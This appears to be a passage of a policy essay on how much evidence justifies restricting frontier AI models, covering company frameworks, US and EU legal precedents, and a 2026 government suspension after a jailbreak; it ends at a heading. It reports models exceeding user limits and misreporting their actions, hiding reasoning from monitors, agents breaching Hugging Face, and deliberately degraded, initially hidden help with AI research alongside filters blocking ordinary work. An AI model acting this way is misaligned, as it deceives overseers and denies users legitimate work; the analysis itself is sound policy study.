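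Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making its model sound impressive. But other people could examine some of the flaws because they were in public software. Maintainers such as Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, had also independently noticed a sudden improvement in security reports written with AI. The case for restriction was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. It was also stronger than a case based on a virology test score, because an attacker can use a flaw in real software at once.

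### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI cited a few days of internal tests and expert opinions, but gave no scores.

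OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It moved the rest to more isolated environments and had automated monitors check the model's reasoning for risky actions. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra did not take part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the breach and the early results had made better containment more urgent.

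On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests showed the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber functions and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. More people could therefore use Astra after OpenAI had confirmed the hazard than while it was still in doubt. Widening access after this finding is consistent because the risk depends on the safeguards as well as the capability. But the decision to release then depended on how well the safeguards worked, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a model has crossed a threshold.

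The sequence also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not said what those safeguards would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed this out at the time. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, but it worked out much of the response in a few weeks, when the model was already finished or nearly finished. By mid-August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

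A standard of "cannot rule out" is also likely to restrict more models over time. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic 2026). By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity.

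Such restrictions can become permanent without anyone confirming the original suspicion. In July 2026, five months after the laboratory trial's null result, Anthropic was still promising to maintain or improve its protections against biological misuse. Newer models and the low cost of filters may well justify this. But if no finding could lead a company to loosen a safeguard, the company should say that the safeguard no longer depends on the tests.

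### Models that companies hold back

In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set or accurately describe what it had done. A policy based only on capability thresholds could have missed this problem, because it was a failure of behaviour rather than a new dangerous capability. An agent that exceeds its instructions could do harm even if its user has no bad intentions.

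Most of the scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker keeping back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. A carmaker could report how often the brakes failed and what happened when they did. Without comparable figures for the model, outsiders can tell that withholding it was cautious, but not whether a narrower restriction, such as denying it access to users' accounts, would have been enough.

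Two months later, Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. According to these sources, some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. If so, one of the main ways of supervising models is becoming unreliable. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

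The sources are anonymous, and the two dozen people the reporter chose may not represent the thousands of staff. But they know about tests that outsiders have not seen, and several of their claims fit what investigators found after the Hugging Face breach. Their testimony gives outsiders good reason to ask to examine the models, but it is weaker support for the claim that no safeguard could ever work.

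Withholding a model from release also addresses only part of the danger. It keeps criminals from using the model unless they steal it, but the model can still do harm from inside the company, as when agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage, from sealed environments during research to monitoring of models that staff use internally.

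### What the restrictions cost

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model based on Mythos, with broad safeguards. According to Mint, when a user raised a sensitive subject such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, a notice appeared and an older, weaker Claude model took over. Some users complained that ordinary work also triggered the filters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said the filters had interfered with its work on code for running AI models on graphics chips.

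Complaints like these show that mistakes happen, but not how often. To judge a filter, people need to know what share of legitimate requests and what share of dangerous ones it blocks. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in 10,000 is a minor nuisance, while one that blocks a tenth of a virologist's questions may make the model useless for that job. Users lose less when they are sent to a weaker model than when they are refused.

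A second set of limits caused more anger. Anthropic had also made Fable 5 less helpful with research on advanced AI, because it feared that AI could speed up its own development beyond human control. Its documentation said that users would not be able to see when this happened. Futurism reports that researchers accused the company of secretly sabotaging their work, and that Anthropic changed course within about a day. It made the limits visible, said it had made "the wrong trade-off" and apologised. (The government order that suspended Fable 5 later that month was a separate matter.)

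A hidden limit is harder to get around, but it can also make a researcher abandon a good idea because the model gave deliberately poor advice about it. Outside evaluators might also be misled into thinking the model was less capable than it was. The route to harm was also longer than for biological weapons, because the model's help would first have to speed up AI research, and the faster progress would then have to outpace efforts to control it.

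Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because the limits affected people who might build competing models. Will Brown, who leads research at the AI company Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. That doesn't show that competition was the motive, but a company that restricts its rivals' work on safety grounds should expect to have to explain why.

Cyber restrictions can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some businesses and public agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. If a restriction hinders defenders more than attackers, it increases the damage. Vetting users for access can reduce this problem, but a small hospital may find it harder to get approval than a large bank. Supervision also costs money, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about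 20%.

### Companies that grade themselves

The companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests, judge the results and profit from the releases. They can also change the rules. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from its security standard, eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasonably explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards and that a few insiders could add little to it, but the change gave anyone relying on the old standard little notice.

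*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, so a company could do almost anything without violating its policy. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could score higher than they do.

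The scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct, and the researchers accept that scoring involves judgement. A company with a vague policy might still behave well, and precise rules can fail, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year. Its latest tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed this and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but a company that can extend its own deadline after missing it is under less pressure than one that answers to somebody else.

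Supporters reply that early commitments let people act before anyone is hurt. Transformer points out that nobody wants to get evidence of an AI catastrophe by living through one, and that a government that starts writing a law only when a model crosses a threshold may finish two years too late. Past cases give this argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards before any known AI-assisted biological attack, and Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how much harm this prevented, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 without any framework. But a company can restrict a model in days only if it has already built filters and a way to vet users, without waiting for proof of harm.

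This argument for making commitments early doesn't require companies to judge their own compliance. Transformer's writer supports the commitments but expects companies to ignore them under competitive pressure unless someone enforces them. He wants governments to require companies to write such plans and follow them, while leaving the thresholds open until the science improves.

Anthropic promises a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were right. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must seek a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters to the assessment. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold,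 and it revised its definition of the threshold in April and July 2026.

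## What the law requires before a hazard can be restricted

A government needs legal authority to order a company to hold back an AI model, and may have to defend its evidence in court, whereas a company can hold back its own model on a suspicion. Judges worked out many of the legal requirements decades ago, in disputes over chemicals and animal feed. They let regulators act before anyone had proved harm, but required more than the existence of a hazard. Among recent AI laws, the EU's AI Act lets officials take a model off the market, while those in California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they know.

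### Benzene and significant risk

By 1976 studies had shown that workers who breathed large amounts of benzene, an industrial chemical also found in petrol, were more likely to get leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the US workplace limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1 ppm, although it had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. OSHA presumed that no level of any cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could survive.

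OSHA's policy was *hazard-based*, meaning that it restricted a substance because of the harm it can cause. *Risk-based* regulation also considers how much of the substance people breathe and how likely they are to fall ill at that level. Under its hazard-based policy, OSHA did not need to ask whether 10 ppm was dangerous. When it invited comments on the new limit, it asked only whether 1 ppm was achievable.

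The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit because the agency had not first found that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

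Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure presented a significant risk. This is easy to misread as a requirement to show that harm is more likely than not. Suppose officials consider a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic significant. Under Stevens's standard, they would have to show that the virology model probably creates a chance of at least 1%, but not that an epidemic will probably happen. (Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so it never had a majority. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but thought it could rely on expert opinion where nobody could calculate one.)

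The standard was less demanding than OSHA feared. Stevens allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and said it need not wait for deaths. OSHA could also require air monitoring and medical tests where exposure was below the limit, to check whether its assumptions were right. Reporting duties for AI developers could similarly help regulators check the assumptions behind a restriction.

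OSHA might have won using the industry's own figures. One witness estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk to each worker of at most 1 in 90,000 per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The career risk is far closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. But OSHA declined to rely on the estimate, insisting that it had to choose the most protective level. In 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with a risk assessment.

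The estimate also shows why industry objected. OSHA expected the new limit to cost $34 million a year, on top of $266 million for equipment. If the limit prevented two deaths every six years, the yearly costs alone would be about $100 million per death. The benzene decision left open whether OSHA had to weigh such costs against the benefits. The next year, in a case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. US workplace law therefore requires the regulator to show a significant risk first, but then lets it reduce that risk as far as is feasible. The expected-loss rule is stricter about costs but more flexible about evidence, because it would permit a very cheap measure against a very small risk.

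Many capability thresholds resemble OSHA's cancer policy. A developer that restricts the virology model because of its score has considered what the model can do, but perhaps not who could use it or what else they would need to cause harm. A company may choose to restrict a model on that basis, but a US regulator with a law like OSHA's could not rely on the score alone.

### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

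Four years before the benzene decision, a federal appeals court accepted much less certain evidence. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule on the lead that refiners added to petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages over five years. Manufacturers argued that the law required proof of actual harm. A panel of three judges overturned the rule two to one, but the court reheard the case with nine judges and upheld the rule five to four.

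The majority reasoned that a town can be in danger from a hurricane and escape without damage, so a law about danger must allow action before harm occurs. They treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can be enough. Where the evidence was at the frontier of science, they did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but they did rule out "hunches or wild guesses".

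Better proof was hard to get because everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They also could not ethically give people dangerous doses. Researchers who study AI and biological weapons face similar limits.

The manufacturers also argued that lead from cars had to be dangerous by itself before it could be restricted. The judges replied with an example in which air and food each contribute 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Neither source is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is a definite threat. A regulator could use this argument against a developer that says its model adds only slightly to the help already available from other models. The argument would be stronger if attackers combined several models than if they needed only one.

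In a separate section of the Clean Air Act, Congress demanded more proof for a more disruptive measure. The EPA had to find an actual adverse effect before it could trigger nationwide air-quality rules, which applied regardless of cost. Before banning an additive outright, the EPA also had to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. A similar clause in an AI law would require officials to consider which model people would switch to before withdrawing one.

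The lead and benzene decisions conflict less than they seem to. In the lead case, the EPA had found a "significant risk of harm", a finding OSHA had skipped in the benzene case. The judges in the lead case also gave great weight to the EPA's reading of "endanger". US agencies have been less able to count on such deference since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws for themselves. If Congress wanted an AI regulator to act before harm occurs, it would have to say so clearly in the law.

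### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 EU governments banned four antibiotics that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. Nobody had proved that this happened. Before the ban, the EU's own scientific committee had examined Danish evidence on one of the drugs, virginiamycin, and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued over the ban.

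The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reprints the court's press release, which explains that authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. They must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows, and they may not set the acceptable risk at zero. A passage of the judgment quoted by Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, rules out measures based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The evidentiary standard therefore lies somewhere between conjecture and proof. (Philosophers' versions of the precautionary principle can be more or less demanding than this.)

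Politicians may overrule their scientific advisers but must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. In the court's view, scientists should estimate the risk, and elected or politically accountable people should decide how much of it society will accept. Segnana agrees, but one could object, following Rudner, that estimating a probability also involves value judgements.

The court cited three studies that supported a link, and noted that resistance is almost irreversible. The ban was also provisional, since EU governments had said they might reconsider it after further research. The scientific committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the four drugs, and the court accepted evidence about related antibiotics instead. By analogy, officials might restrict a new AI model partly on evidence about its predecessor, which would help when trials take longer than the time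 between models. The comparison would be weaker if the developer had changed the safeguards.

Under this standard, a filter on the virology model would probably survive a challenge, because officials could point to the model's test score and to trials in which AI helped novices solve biology problems, rather than relying on conjecture. But Segnana stresses that the EU judges looked only for obvious errors and left the authorities wide discretion, so a court could uphold a restriction that is a poor choice.

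### When the EU can withdraw a model

The EU AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*. Roughly, this means a risk that comes from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Because the harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, the rules can apply before anyone has suffered it.

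The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject arguments that are not well enough supported. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, a shift that OSHA tried and failed to make with benzene. The consequences of not meeting that burden are much lighter under the Act, however. The developer can keep selling the model, but must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

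The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation with a formal alert, or can warn that a particular model poses a concrete risk. The Commission may then demand documents and test the model. Riegler and colleagues note that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 and can restrict a model's availability.

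| Step | What the law requires | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Developer reports the figure |
| Alert about a particular model | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | Scientific panel |
| Request to reduce the risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Commission |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Commission |

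A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires stronger evidence for a request for safeguards than for an alert. It doesn't state a still higher standard of proof for withdrawal, even though that is the most drastic step. Judges would probably apply their existing rules, so the Commission would need at least a scientific assessment and a reason why a milder measure would not be enough. A suspicion from the scientific panel should be enough to start an inquiry, but it would be a weak basis for a recall.

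### Proportionality

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable (it helps to achieve a legitimate aim), necessary (nothing less burdensome would work equally well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies these tests to the evaluations that regulators may demand from developers. Several contributors to the paper work for the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

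They would judge an evaluation's suitability by how realistic it is, whether it can detect changes in a model's ability, how closely it relates to the risk in question, and whether it follows sound measurement practice. The evaluation must also account for the pathway from the model to harm. The written virology test does well on some of these criteria but poorly on realism.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving on to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. As an example, they compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In the cheapest, HonestCyberEval, the model is shown the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even then is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and costs more to set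 up. CyberGym covers more flaws in more varied software and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require the cheapest test from all developers and the others only from those whose models pass it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for comparing how informative such tests are.

The same three questions apply to restrictions. In the invented epidemic example, safeguards cost $0.2 billion and prevent half the harm, while withdrawal costs $5 billion and prevents 60% of it. Both are suitable. Withdrawal also passes the necessity test, because the cheaper option is not equally effective. But it would fail the balancing test. If the chance of a $100 billion epidemic is 2%, choosing withdrawal over safeguards costs an extra $4.8 billion and avoids only an extra $0.2 billion of expected harm.

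Balancing is more lenient towards officials than the expected-loss rule, since they lose only if the burden *clearly* outweighs the benefit. At a 40% chance of an epidemic, withdrawal would avoid $4 billion more harm than safeguards would, for the same $4.8 billion. The expected-loss rule would still favour safeguards, but a judge might well uphold the withdrawal.

Mougan and colleagues, however, think precaution gives regulators a strong reason to keep testing until they have adequate confidence in their estimate of the risk. That argument is sensible for testing, which rarely deprives anyone of a useful product. It would be a weaker argument for keeping a model off the market, because a developer could lose months of sales while officials looked for certainty that no test can provide.

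### Open-weight models and the missing evidence

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration responded to President Biden's request for advice on open-weight AI models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. The agency assessed marginal risk, which is the risk open models add compared with closed models and other existing technology. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act.

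The NTIA report fits the first situation that "unestablished" can describe, in which researchers have not yet done the work. People sometimes mistakenly cite it as a finding that open models are safe. The report recommended doing the work, which made sense only if somebody followed the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025, and in July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

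Written tests, a laboratory trial, reports of real attacks and comparisons of open and closed models have since supplied much of the missing evidence. Restricting one more open model of ordinary ability would achieve less now than in 2024, because good substitutes are already on thousands of computers. But the case for delaying the *first* open model with a new dangerous capability is now stronger, because tests show how quickly such capabilities can emerge. The new evidence therefore does not simply reverse the NTIA's finding.

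### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The second decision was Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The California bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. On paper, this was a risk-based rule, because it depended on the chance of harm as well as the capability. But the bill did not specify how large a chance was unreasonable, so developers would have had to guess what a court would decide.

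Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence, and asked a group of experts for advice.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the experts published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It mainly recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more about their safety practices, outsiders can check those claims, the law protects whistleblowers, and the state collects reports of harm after release. The experts argued for considering many kinds of evidence, partly because the science of testing AI is immature. They also wanted laws that would produce better evidence. These recommendations address part of Newsom's complaint about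 SB 1047, but they don't settle how much evidence would justify keeping a model off the market.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation by showing that a developer broke its own plan, made misleading statements or failed to report. Officials do not have to prove that a model is too dangerous to release, because SB 53 does not let the state block a release on that ground.

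The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's or user's control. It excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a sensible baseline, under which a developer can cite a textbook containing the same facts but not a rival's model.

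The reporting rules are less successful. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But several kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Commentators understandably doubted whether state law covered the breach of Hugging Face, in which agents stole data but injured nobody. Near misses would give regulators evidence they lack, but regulators may not hear about them because the law requires so much harm before an incident must be reported.

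The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

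When *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared, legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering yearly outside audits. These would make it harder for a company to grade itself, but how much they add depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its plan, a company with a bad plan could still pass.

### Whether compute can stand in for risk

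California vetoed SB 1047, which could have banned AI models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A year later it adopted SB 53, which uses the same threshold but mostly requires paperwork.

Legislators like compute because developers can calculate it before training begins. For a typical language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. It reaches California's after about 170 trillion. Nobody needs to run a capability test, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately performing badly.

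The number of training operations is only loosely related to what a model can do, and it doesn't reflect who will use the model or with what safeguards. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses a growing number of dangerous models. As chips get cheaper, more and more ordinary models exceed it. The model that Riegler and colleagues tested has 1.2 billion parameters and would need about 1,400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. Excluding that model is arguably correct, because it could do very little without the tools around it, but the threshold would also miss the system formed by the model and its tools.

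Compute is a rough measure of danger, so a compute threshold is a fair way to choose which developers must run tests, but not which models to ban. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a threshold catches eight of them along with 12 harmless ones. Requiring tests for all 20 would waste some money on the 12 harmless ones. Withdrawing all 20 would deprive people of those 12 and leave two dangerous models on sale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary", and advises legislators to decide first what a threshold should achieve and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

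Capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, since a model without a dangerous ability can't contribute it to an attack. But capability takes longer to measure, and a high score still shows only a hazard, not how likely it is to cause harm. A law that restricted all high-scoring models equally, whatever their safeguards, would repeat OSHA's mistake with benzene, which was to tighten an exposure limit without first finding a significant risk. Legislators could avoid this by presuming that a high-scoring model poses a significant risk, but letting the developer rebut the presumption with evidence that its safeguards work.

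Legislators must also decide who should have to produce the evidence. The AI Act assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer, distributor and importer. Riegler and colleagues argue that none of these clearly fits someone who makes an existing model dangerous by building tools around it. They would give the duty to assess a system to whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. This seems right for a company that sells an automated hacking system, but it would be excessive for every hobbyist who connects a model to a search tool. Legislators would therefore need another threshold, and compute would not help them set it.

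## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. It used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send abroad. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Officials acted because researchers had got past one model's safeguards. The officials described a danger but did not claim that anyone had used the technique in an attack.

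### The executive order and the release

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

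Trump had rejected a stronger draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the rejection to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the signed version expressly disclaims any power to require developers to get a licence or advance clearance for a model.

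Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, a week later, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and came with the broad filters that had annoyed many users. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this would be the first test of the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be true, but the agencies still had more than seven weeks to decide which models the order covered.

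### From the jailbreak to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models, found a way to get past the filters and have Fable 5 look for security flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

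On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

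Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter interrupts harmless coding work more often.

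### The government's reasons

Sacks gave the administration's case on June 13, saying that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. The government then issued the order "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks called Anthropic inconsistent because it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

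Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* quotes and disputes this remark.

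People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say that officials gave no details when they set the 90-minute deadline. Both sides agree that Anthropic left Fable 5 online after officials asked it to take the model down. Ignoring reports of jailbreaks would be a reason to trust a company's safeguards less in future, but it would not be evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous.

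Officials also had older grievances. Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials threatened export controls over it. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off access when asked, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have affected the timing of the order more than the reason for it. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after a dispute over military use of its models, but Sacks said this had nothing to do with the order.

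### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said on the evening of the shutdown that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which concerned a narrow technique. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the government lifted the controls, reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

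Anthropic made these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the answer, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known flaws and code with planted flaws, and had found no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

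Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is notable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but it is Anthropic's account of the finding. The finding also concerns how hard the filters are to bypass, and does not confirm that weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5.

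### The security experts' letter

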